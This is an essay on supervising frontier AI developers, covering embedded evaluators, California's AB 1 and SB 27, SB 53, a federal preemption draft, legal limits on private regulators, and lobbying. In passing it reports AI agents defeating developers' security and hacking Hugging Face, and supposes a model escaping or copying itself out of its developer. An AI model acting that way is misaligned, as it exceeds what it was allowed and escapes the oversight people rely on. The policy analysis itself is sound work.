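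Capture, in which officials start to see problems as the firm sees them, is harder to measure. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University professor, why it had missed the dangers before the financial crisis. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* relayed the views of staff who thought the teams stationed at big banks deferred too much to the bankers. One of them had noticed this deference within three weeks of starting the job.

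Regulators can rotate their inspectors, and the NRC normally limits a resident to seven years at one plant. Each move wastes some of the knowledge that made the inspector useful. In AI, rotation may also move an inspector who has read OpenAI's unpublished methods to an office at Google a year later. Evaluators would need strict confidentiality rules, and a developer might reasonably ask to withhold some secrets from them.

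Access doesn't guarantee that inspectors recognize what they see. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the Government Accountability Office found that Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff had known of some warning signs without understanding how serious they were. The NRC had also considered ordering the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but then accepted a later date that suited the owner better.

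Supervision failed in a more ordinary way at Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors identified problems but didn't press hard enough. The bank grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day in March 2023, and regulators closed it the next morning. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, which Michael Barr led and published seven weeks later, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had been preparing to lower its rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank collapsed first.

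According to Barr's review, supervisors kept gathering evidence when they should have acted, partly because the Federal Reserve had encouraged them to be more certain before making demands. As the bank grew, it had also moved to a different supervisory team, which needed time to learn about it. A frontier developer can double its computing power and replace its main model within a year, so its supervisors would face the same difficulty more often.

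Customers and investors knew nothing of the 31 findings until the bank had failed. Publishing them might have caused the run earlier, which is why bank supervisors keep such findings secret. AI developers face no equivalent of a run, so a state could copy the NRC and publish findings after a delay, without the details that might help an attacker.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Most AI laws cover developers based on their models, usually on how much computing went into training them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a frontier AI law should instead cover developers based on characteristics of the company. It could apply to any developer that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research, and address the company's activities as a whole.

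One of their reasons is that training computation has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding. It almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed that month. Models of this type also do better with more computing time to answer a question, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

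Counting computation is difficult too. A training run may fail halfway and restart from a saved copy, and a law has to specify whether the repeated work counts. It must also specify whether to count the computation a developer uses to generate artificial training data. Suppose a model above the threshold discovers a much more efficient design, and the company uses that design to train an equally capable successor with a tenth of the computation. The successor would escape a law that covers only large training runs, unless legislators had anticipated this.

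A company's research spending is easier to establish, and it doesn't depend on which training methods are currently popular. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that some risks have little to do with any one model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system or a spy stealing research secrets. Bank supervisors already work this way, examining a bank's management and controls as well as its individual loans.

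A spending threshold would miss a company that spends little but builds something dangerous, perhaps by copying a larger competitor's methods. It would also cover a company that spends heavily on harmless research, unless the law defines the relevant kind of research. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept some role for rules about models and don't endorse any particular set of duties. A covered company could owe the state anything from a yearly report to continuous inspection.

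Their argument fits supervision especially well because they think the main purpose of a frontier law for now is to help the public and the government learn what the risks are. An official who visits a company every week can ask about a danger that nobody foresaw when the legislature wrote the list of topics. But they also warn of the "government's dearth of technical expertise", which would limit what that official understood.

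### California's November report

California began to move from disclosure toward supervision in the fall of 2026. In a September order, Newsom sped up the new auditing laws and commissioned recommendations on further oversight. The order's opening paragraphs cite apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that defeated their developers' security. California has unusual leverage because, by the order's count, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there.

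California's Government Operations Agency published its report on November 18, after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who had earlier proposed a market of licensed private regulators. According to the governor's announcement, the report recommends that the state, instead of the companies, set mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies. Companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and prepare verified ways to shut their models down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

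The report also recommends giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. This goes beyond what bank examiners or nuclear inspectors usually do, because the state would regulate how fast a technology advances as well as how safely a company uses it.

State standards would remove Birch's advantage from vague wording. But if a standard required safeguards to block a set share of harmful requests, the government would have to choose the test requests, keep them secret and replace them as models changed. This is more work than reading the developers' own frameworks, and no California agency does it today.

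Some of the recommendations, including baseline standards and a "kill switch", were in the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom has called the veto "the right decision at the time", the Lost Coast Outpost reported. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

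### The ASSURE Act

On December 7, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1), the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, which would rewrite SB 53 and add outside evaluators and emergency powers. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarizes the main changes. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a section-by-section commentary by a writer on AI, also describes the new computing threshold.

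| Subject | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | More than 10^25 |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Harm that makes a risk "catastrophic" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | One death or serious injury |
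| Assessment of catastrophic risk | As the developer's framework provides | Required before internal use and before release |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours; one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
| Outside oversight | Whatever the developer arranges | Evaluators whom the state assigns to work inside large developers |
| Emergency powers | None | Cal OES can issue orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release |

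AB 1 identifies large developers by their research spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, but keeps a computing threshold for models. The spending test covers well-funded laboratories with few sales, which SB 53's revenue test misses. The lower computing threshold is the same as the one above which the EU presumes systemic risk.

Developers would have to complete the internal-use assessment before giving a powerful model access to their code, even if they never sell that model. They would have to consider recursive self-improvement, which, according to Mowshowitz, the bill adds to the catastrophic risks it covers.

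The reduction from 50 casualties to one is more debatable. It spares engineers and officials from estimating casualties, but almost any powerful technology can seriously injure one person, so developers could no longer use the word "catastrophic" to identify which risks deserve the most work. The bill would need to rely on the kind of danger, such as a model escaping its developer's control, to keep attention on the worst cases.

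Under AB 1, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' hack of Hugging Face within a day of discovering it, whether or not anyone was hurt. Officials should treat such an early report as an alarm and ask for a full account later.

### What an embedded evaluator could do

AB 1's evaluators resemble the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, but the state might not employ them, since Washenko (2026) describes them as third-party auditors in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. Unlike in Illinois, developers could not pick a lenient evaluator, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that this difference is important.

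At Alder, the developer with the strict framework, a good evaluator could sit with the team that tests safeguards against harmful requests. If the team used a model to write the 1,000 test requests, the evaluator could read 50 of them and notice they were too easy. An auditor who arrived ten months later would probably find a record showing that Alder had met its 99 percent target. The evaluator could also hear about an agent's escape from the engineers who discovered it, rather than wait for Alder's lawyers to decide whether it was reportable.

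How much an evaluator inside the company can achieve depends on what happens when the two disagree. An evaluator who can only write a memo is in roughly the same position as the Boeing employees whose concerns never left the company. Bank examiners have more influence because their findings come with deadlines and an established procedure for imposing harsher measures. Under AB 1, Cal OES could respond to evaluators' concerns with an emergency order, but that is a poor remedy when the only problem is that a test was too easy. A written finding with a deadline for correction would suit most disagreements better.

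Officials would face great pressure to wait for better evidence before using the emergency power, as they did at Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is trying to copy itself out of the company. If the model earns $100 million a month, suspending it for ten days would cost about $33 million in sales, and the alarm would probably be false. It would help to agree beforehand on the evidence that justifies a short suspension, and to have the developer practice one. A suspension order also works only while the developer controls every copy of the model, so it can do little about a model whose weights are already public.

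### Supporters and critics

The bill's sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and Secure AI Project. Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill, expects its technical problems to be fixed, and lists individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who welcomed it. No frontier developer appears to have taken a formal position in the bill's first days. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also wants to amend it, and he welcomed Newsom's change of mind.

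Companies are most likely to fight the shutdown power. Moses (2026) writes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that AI laboratories tend to oppose letting the government shut down their models, and the 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed met enormous industry opposition. A developer can fairly object that a frightened official might stop a valuable product on weak evidence. The federal government's unexplained action against Anthropic's models in June makes that worry more credible.

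Another common complaint is that strict rules protect large companies from small competitors. Mowshowitz replies that the bill's meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would bear most of the burden. That reply is mostly convincing, but a young company that had just passed $100 million in research spending would feel the cost of an evaluator much more than Google would.

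Some developers want more government involvement, at least in general terms. According to Newsweek, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote after the bills appeared that industry standards "aren't enough on their own". Microsoft has also proposed government evaluation of advanced models, though supporting evaluation in a policy paper doesn't commit a company to accepting an inspector in its offices.

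A companion bill, State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, would use supervision to slow AI development. It would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). These developers could use only a set share of their computing power for research, and would have to wait for a period after finishing a model before using it to automate that research. With a 60-day wait, a company that finished a model on March 1 could sell it immediately but could not use it to help build a successor until April 30. If the company changed the model's weights in the meantime, the wait would start again.

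Lifland and colleagues support both bills but are more excited about SB 27, because they want AI development to slow down. A legislator who only wants better oversight could vote for AB 1 and reject SB 27. SB 27 would still need something like AB 1, since officials can't enforce a limit on research computing unless someone can check what the computers are doing.

White notes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislature's session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027. Moses explains that a California law ordinarily takes effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make it urgent. AB 1 might therefore not apply until 2028, while SB 27's limits are supposed to start in April 2027. Newsom planned an executive order to begin the administrative work before either bill passes.

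Massachusetts could require independent testing sooner. Its Senate passed a bill that would have independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, but the House version has no such provision. The two chambers have until January 5 to agree (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

### Whether a state can find the people

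If California assigned four evaluators to each of six large developers and kept 16 specialists in a central office to check their work, it would need 40 people. At $500,000 each for salary, equipment and overhead, they would cost $20 million a year, twice the budget of the federal testing center. If the six developers shared the bill equally, each would pay about $3.3 million. That is less than 0.1 percent of the research budget for a company spending $5 billion a year on research, but 3.3 percent for one at the $100 million threshold.

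Money is a smaller obstacle than it first appears if the legislature charges developers fees and lets the agency pay well. Ordinary civil-service salaries would not attract many people who could earn several times as much at the company they were evaluating. Britain's AI Security Institute has hired more than 100 technical staff, so a government can recruit such people when it offers interesting work, quick hiring and pay above the usual scale. But the institute serves a whole country, and several American states competing for the same few hundred specialists would struggle to match it.

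Using private evaluators would let California start sooner with fewer state employees. The state would still need people who can recognize a bad evaluation, or it would depend on the evaluators as completely as it now depends on the developers. Cal OES, which would issue the emergency orders, has little background in this work. AB 1 includes a section on a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which could house that expertise if the legislature funds it. A proposed ballot measure would instead create an independent AI Safety Commission with authority to regulate frontier developers, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan adviser.

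States may also be gentler supervisors than the federal government. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared state and federal bank examiners, who take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did at the same banks. The researchers attributed the gap partly to states' concern for the local economy and partly to differences in staff and resources, and found little sign that examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks.

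California has an even stronger local interest in its AI companies, whose employees and investors pay a great deal of state tax. An evaluator who recommended delaying a major release could face pressure from people worried about the state budget. Paying evaluators from a fund that legislators can't easily cut would protect them somewhat. Publishing their findings after a delay would also help, because officials would know that the public would eventually read any warning they ignored.

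## Legal limits and public accountability when firms do the state's work

Suppose Birch, the imaginary developer with the vague framework, releases a model after its committee judges that the added risk is not substantial. Criminals then use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients die. Birch followed its own rules, so the attorney general probably can't penalize it under SB 53 for breaking its framework. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 53 imposes no liability on developers for downstream misuse, whereas the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required them to take steps to prevent it.

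The patients' families can still sue Birch for negligence under ordinary law. They would have to prove that a careful developer would have held the model back, and that Birch's failure to do so caused the deaths. But nobody can appeal the release decision, because no official made it, and voters can't remove Birch's committee.

If a state agency had approved the model, it would have had to explain its approval, and opponents could have asked a court to overturn it before the attack. After the attack, though, the families would struggle to collect anything from the government. In 1984 the Supreme Court threw out lawsuits over aircraft that the FAA had certified under a system of spot checks, because Congress has kept the government's immunity for decisions that involve policy judgment. Leaving the decision to Birch gives victims a company to sue, but everyone else loses the chance to object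 in time. The right to sue doesn't make up for that loss when a catastrophe's damages would exceed everything the company owns.

### What agencies owe the public

Most of a federal agency's duties to the public come from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 and the Freedom of Information Act of 1966. States have their own versions of both laws.

| Duty | What an agency owes | What the state AI laws provide instead |
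|---|---|---|
| Reasons | An explanation that fits the evidence in its records | A justification for material changes to a framework, and a summary of risk assessments at release |
| Hearings | Public comment on proposed rules; usually a hearing for someone who may lose a license | Nothing for the public |
| Open records | Any document a member of the public requests, with exceptions | A redacted framework; incident reports stay confidential in California |
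| Judicial review | A court can set aside an unlawful or unreasonable decision | The attorney general can sue over broken commitments; nobody can ask a court to set aside a weak framework as unreasonable |
| Answering to elected officials | Legislators control its budget and can question its leaders | Yearly anonymized totals in California; an elected attorney general decides whether to sue |

New York will restore a little public participation. Its oversight office is a public agency, so the public will be able to comment on any rules it proposes. Developers' frameworks will still take effect without public comment.

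Most constitutional protections bind only the government, so they don't fill the gap. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a customer argued that an electric company had violated her right to due process by cutting off her power without a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against her, although the company was a heavily regulated monopoly. An AI developer's customers would probably lose a similar case. If Alder, the developer with the strict framework, wrongly flags a university biologist as a weapons risk and closes the account, the biologist has whatever appeal Alder's terms of service allow, even though the law requires Alder to follow the framework that led to the mistake.

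Whoever decides to release a much more dangerous model, or chooses the safeguard target that all later versions must meet, should give reasons and allow people to object. Public procedures are too slow for an agency to hold hearings on every weekly change to a model, but these larger decisions come up less often and affect far more people.

### Private bodies with public power

The private nondelegation doctrine limits how far Congress can hand government power to private bodies. In the classic case, *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), Congress had tried to stabilize the coal industry by letting the largest producers and the miners' representatives agree on maximum working hours that also bound smaller producers. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the companies setting the rules competed with those that had to obey them.

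Congress then passed a new law under which boards of coal producers proposed prices and a federal commission approved or changed them. The Court upheld that law in 1940. A private body can propose, calculate and inspect, as long as a public body makes the final decision.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) applied this distinction to a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies pay a share of their revenue into the fund. A private nonprofit forecasts how much money the fund will need each quarter, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the forecast to set the share. The Court upheld the arrangement six to three because the nonprofit only advises the commission, which makes the final decision. The majority was not persuaded by the lower court's objection that the commission almost never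 changed the forecasts.

The doctrine guarantees less public control than it appears to, because an agency can satisfy the Constitution by having the legal power to overrule a private body, even if it lacks the staff to notice when it should. The FAA, for example, could at any time have taken back the decisions about the 737 MAX that it had delegated to Boeing's employees.

| Arrangement | Whom the private body controls | Likely result under the doctrine |
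|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety framework | Only the developer that wrote it | Valid |
| Illinois auditor | Nobody; it reports its findings | Valid |
| Federally licensed verifier that recommends changes | Nobody, if the developer can refuse | Probably valid |
| Licensed private regulator that writes rules and fines its clients | Developers that must buy its services | Doubtful unless officials can review the rules and fines |
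| Self-regulatory organization | All members, including those that opposed a rule | Valid if an agency can reject or change its rules, and probably if it can review an expulsion before it takes effect |

The caution in the last row reflects recent cases. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, probably could not expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. In 2020 Congress authorized a private authority to write national horse racing rules, but an appeals court struck the law down because the Federal Trade Commission had too little power over the rules. Congress then let the commission rewrite them. The same court accepted that change but still objected to the authority's enforcement powers, while other appeals courts upheld the whole scheme. After *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court told the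 lower courts to reconsider the racing cases.

States face similar limits under their own constitutions and the federal guarantee of due process. In 1928 the Supreme Court struck down a Seattle ordinance that let neighboring landowners veto a home for the elderly poor. California would invite the same objection if it let a group of large developers decide whether a competitor could release a model.

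The doctrine doesn't help the hospital's patients, because it applies when a private body exercises power over others on the government's behalf. Legally, a company deciding how much risk to accept from its own product isn't exercising that kind of power, even if the risk falls on the public. The arrangement that leaves developers the most discretion is therefore also the safest from challenge under the doctrine.

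Antitrust law is a bigger practical obstacle to a self-regulatory organization. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, an article from George Washington University's law school, argues that these organizations will become a main form of American AI governance because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened agencies, but it treats antitrust as the central legal limit on them. If six developers agree to delay any model that fails a shared test, they may be protecting the public or slowing down a rival. State backing does not always protect such an organization from an antitrust case. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed one against North Carolina's dental board, which had driven cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the market, because practicing dentists controlled the board and the state did not actively supervise it.

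### Safety reports as compelled speech

When a state makes a company publish something, it regulates the company's speech, so the First Amendment applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts use. Strict scrutiny is the usual test for a law that dictates what someone must say. It requires a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored rule, and the state usually loses. The *Central Hudson* test, used for commercial speech, requires that a rule directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. The *Zauderer* test, the easiest for the state to meet, allows required disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", serve a substantial interest and don't unduly burden the company.

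Courts have become less willing to use the easiest test. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required in pregnancy centers opposed to abortion, because abortion is a controversial topic. Companies now use that ruling to fight disclosures on unrelated subjects. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a city's notice about cell phone radiation in 2019. Later panels of the court rejected cancer warnings about a weedkiller and a chemical found in food, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

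A 2024 Ninth Circuit ruling is more worrying for AI safety reporting requirements. California had required online services to report how their products might harm children and how they would reduce that harm. The court blocked the requirement under strict scrutiny because it made companies give opinions about harmful content. Those reports were for the attorney general, not the public, so keeping AI safety reports confidential wouldn't necessarily protect a reporting requirement from a similar challenge.

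The first big test of an AI disclosure law is xAI's lawsuit against California's AB 2013. The law requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data that covers twelve topics, such as the data's sources and whether it includes personal information. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models, and applied the *Central Hudson* test. He also rejected, for now, xAI's argument that the law is too vague, partly because it follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a list of required topics.

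That reasoning helps SB 53, which also lists the topics a company must cover. But Bernal wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning in the end, and xAI appealed. In July the Knight Institute argued in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting transparency laws, that developers control access to information the public needs as consumers and citizens.

A model's release date, supported languages and test scores are facts about a product, so California should have little trouble defending SB 53's requirement to disclose them. Requiring a company to disclose its assessment of catastrophic risk is harder to defend, since the assessment involves judgment about a disputed danger. California could answer that the children's law made companies judge other people's speech, whereas SB 53 requires a developer to assess only its own product and lets it choose the method. The distinction is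 a good one, but a court that blocked a weedkiller warning might not accept it.

Two California climate laws have so far fit this pattern. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked SB 261, which requires companies to report their climate-related financial risks, but let the state go ahead with SB 253, which requires them to report emissions. King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261* (2026) describes the January argument over whether the laws require factual, uncontroversial disclosures. The temporary order doesn't settle that question, but a quantity of emissions is easier to defend as a fact than a prediction of risk is.

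Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, tie those facts to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. This advice could make AI safety reports more useful. An official can compare results across companies when reports include facts such as "Novices completed 12 steps with the model and 7 with a search engine." A requirement to give judgments such as "We consider the risk acceptable" is easier to challenge in court and gives the official much less information. A legislature can also rely less on what companies publish and regulate what they do, by requiring the test itself or giving inspectors access.

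### The Great American AI Act

Congress could remove the state duties without waiting for a court. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, a restriction lawyers call preemption.

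The bar has large exceptions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) leaves in place laws of general applicability, the common law under which injured people sue, and state rules on activities at or after a model's release. So California could probably continue its consumer-protection case against OpenAI. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call found nothing in the bill that distinguishes this from preemption.

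The effect on California's new bills is harder to predict. SB 27's limits on research computing clearly regulate development, and so would an order under AB 1 to stop a training run. An order to withdraw a model already on sale might survive, since it concerns what happens after release. Courts would have to decide how to treat an evaluator whose work covers both development and released models.

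The draft would replace the state laws with federal duties for large developers that closely resemble SB 53's, including the same ten framework topics and the same 15-day deadline for incident reports. Several parts of the draft are stronger than SB 53, in addition to the twice-yearly checks by licensed verifiers. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a developer that went 90 days without a required framework could face a penalty of up to $90 million. The Commerce Department could set risk thresholds and testing methods after taking public comment, which would restore two of the public duties that SB 53 leaves out. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and sue under the federal law.

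The timing is a serious weakness. If the draft became law on March 1, 2027, the bar on state laws would appear to start that day, but developers would have until March 1, 2028, to publish a federal framework and hire a verifier. For up to a year, neither state nor federal law might require them to have a framework. The bar, the framework duty and the audits would all expire on March 1, 2030, unless Congress renewed them. The states would therefore go three years without their own laws but have the main federal protections for about two.

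The public would also see less of the audits under the federal draft than under the Illinois law, which makes developers publish a redacted version of each report. The draft exempts the reports from the Freedom of Information Act and has the federal AI center publish only combined findings from time to time.

If a verifier approved Birch's framework and the hospital attack followed, the families might also be unable to sue the verifier. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes verifiers as immune from claims over models they have audited. The immunity in the bill's text is a little narrower. It covers losses from a catastrophic risk, with an exception for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which a plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Proof of carelessness wouldn't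 be enough. A company that lost $2 billion in property would have no claim against the verifier, even if the misconduct was deliberate.

The case for one national rule is reasonable, because a developer trains a model once and sells it in every state. The sponsors also want to avoid holding back American developers. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation replied that the draft would turn "the current floor" for state protection into "a federal ceiling", and the Alliance for Secure AI said the draft didn't do enough to justify displacing state laws. The House Democrats' AI commission also criticized the draft, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

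Three years is a long time in this industry. The sponsors released the draft a month before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. If it had been law, a state that wanted to apply the lessons of that hack to model development would have had to wait for Congress. Newsweek reports that the draft still hasn't become a formal bill, and a new Congress begins on January 3, 2027.

### Fast correction and public choice

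Some people think private rules can be more legitimate than state ones. In The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance*, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas law school argues that companies can test a rule on more people than live in many states, study the results and change the rule quickly. Google, he argues, doesn't have to wait for a public comment period, while states often leave failed laws in place for years. He adds that customers who dislike one company's rules can move to another.

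Frazier also objects that a California law can govern how a company in Texas builds its models, although Texans can't vote in California. The democratic concern is fair, but the constitutional argument has become harder to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states, and rejected a nearly automatic rule against laws with such out-of-state effects. The democratic concern also applies to companies, since a Texan harmed by a model built in San Francisco had no vote on the developer's committee.

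Frazier's case is strongest for ordinary product rules. If a chatbot refuses too many medical questions, the company will see complaints within days and can fix the problem that week. A threshold for biological weapons produces no such feedback until an attack happens, and the victims may never have been customers. Frazier admits that the argument depends on a healthy market and that companies may hide what they learn. As a remedy, Frazier proposes a regulatory sandbox, in which a company faces lighter legal consequences for some harms in return for sharing more information with the state. That could work for a tutoring app, but lighter consequences are hard to justify for a model that might help someone attack a hospital.

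Critics are more concerned about who makes the choices under these rules. The legal scholars Julie Cohen and Ari Ezra Waldman use the term "regulatory managerialism" for regulation that borrows corporate management methods such as audits, risk scores and internal assessments. They argue that these methods can turn questions about public values into routine business decisions. This problem differs from symbolic compliance, in which the paperwork achieves little, because a managerial system can work as designed and still leave the important choices to the company.

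Alder's safeguard target shows how this happens. Suppose a filter that blocks 99 percent of harmful requests also refuses 2 percent of legitimate biology questions, and a stricter filter blocks 99.9 percent but refuses 10 percent. If Alder receives 50 million legitimate biology questions a month, the stricter filter lets through a tenth as many harmful requests but turns away 5 million legitimate questions instead of 1 million. Engineers can measure both effects, but no measurement can determine how many students and researchers a company should frustrate to prevent one dangerous answer. An agency choosing the target would have to hear from biologists and security experts, whereas Alder can choose it in a meeting, with its own sales in mind, and publish only the number.

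In *Regulatory Markets*, the journal version of their proposal for licensed private regulators, Hadfield and Clark (2026) call this a democratic deficit. They argue that many decisions in technical AI standards are "deeply value-laden" and should be made by people who answer to the public. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so this criticism comes from within the industry as well as from its opponents.

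Hadfield and Clark's plan would move Alder's choice to the government if officials set both the share of harmful requests a filter must block and the share of legitimate ones it may refuse. But the plan also allows goals based on principles, such as a "reasonably low incidence of accidents" for self-driving cars. The private regulator could easily end up deciding what is reasonable.

According to Hadfield (2026) in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the more basic problem is that governments know little beyond what companies choose to disclose. Hadfield would require developers to register their most advanced models and confidentially tell the government how they trained and tested them. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, much as an employer checks that a worker may legally work. If officials discovered a serious danger,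 they could suspend the registration, and customers would have to stop using the model.

Registration would give the public an official decision to argue about, with reasons a court could review. It would do less about models a company uses only internally, and Hadfield leaves open how the system should handle them. New York's coming registration of developers is only a small step toward such a system.

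### Whether compliance costs protect large companies

The American frontier AI laws mostly avoid a common objection to AI regulation, which is that large companies can afford lawyers and small ones can't. This is a problem for laws that cover every business. Frazier cites an estimate that even updating a privacy policy can consume about a tenth of a startup's monthly budget.

These laws cover a company only if it trains with more than 10^26 operations. One chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would take about 69 million hours to do that many. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, reaching the threshold costs about $139 million. A company above the threshold has only the lighter duties until its annual revenue passes $500 million, when it also needs a framework. McGuireWoods likewise concludes that the federal draft's requirements won't apply to most companies that merely use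 AI.

The objection is stronger for companies just above the threshold. Suppose a verifier charges $4 million for each of the two yearly assessments in the federal draft. The $8 million total is 1.6 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 0.016 percent for one earning $50 billion. Even so, a cost of 1.6 percent is unlikely to put the smaller company out of business. A legislature could reduce the difference by basing fees on revenue, as ARI's common fund for verifiers might.

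The objection applies more strongly to Europe. Its threshold of 10^25 operations corresponds to about $14 million of computing at the same prices, and its duties for models with systemic risk have no revenue threshold. A well-funded startup with 30 employees could reach that computing threshold. California's AB 1 would use the same computing threshold but add a test of research spending, which seems a better way to protect startups.

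### Lobbying and staff moves

The evidence better supports the worry that developers shape the rules they must later meet. OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from about $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others backed Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act.

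Spending on lobbying doesn't prove influence, but there is fairly good evidence that the technology industry's lobbying led California's legislature to drop the audit requirement from SB 53. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the legislature weakened the bill after the industry lobbied, and the legislature's own analysis described the loss of the audit as a concession to opponents. The evidence that lobbying also narrowed the whistleblower rules is weaker, because nobody has established who asked for that change.

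AI companies also want different things from regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and later gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois law that brought the audit back. Companies may support a rule because they believe in it, because they already comply, or because they expect something stricter if it fails, and their public statements rarely show which reason applies.

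People move between the government and the AI industry in both directions. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of safety at the federal testing center in 2024. The center's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the government in 2025 and joined Anthropic. Michael Kratsios was an executive at Scale AI, which sells training data and testing services to developers, before becoming the president's science adviser. As a result, many of the people judging developers have worked for them or may hope to. None of these moves is evidence that anyone did a company a favor, and a government that refused to hire from the industry would have few experts.

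Developers can also influence the standards without persuading any official. SB 53 requires companies to explain how they use industry best practices, and leading developers help write those practices through their trade association, the Frontier Model Forum. Birch could help draft a weak practice, adopt it in its framework, and then hire an auditor to confirm that it had followed the framework. Every step would be legal, and much of the process would be public. None of the three state frontier laws requires the people who write industry best practices to explain whose interests they considered.
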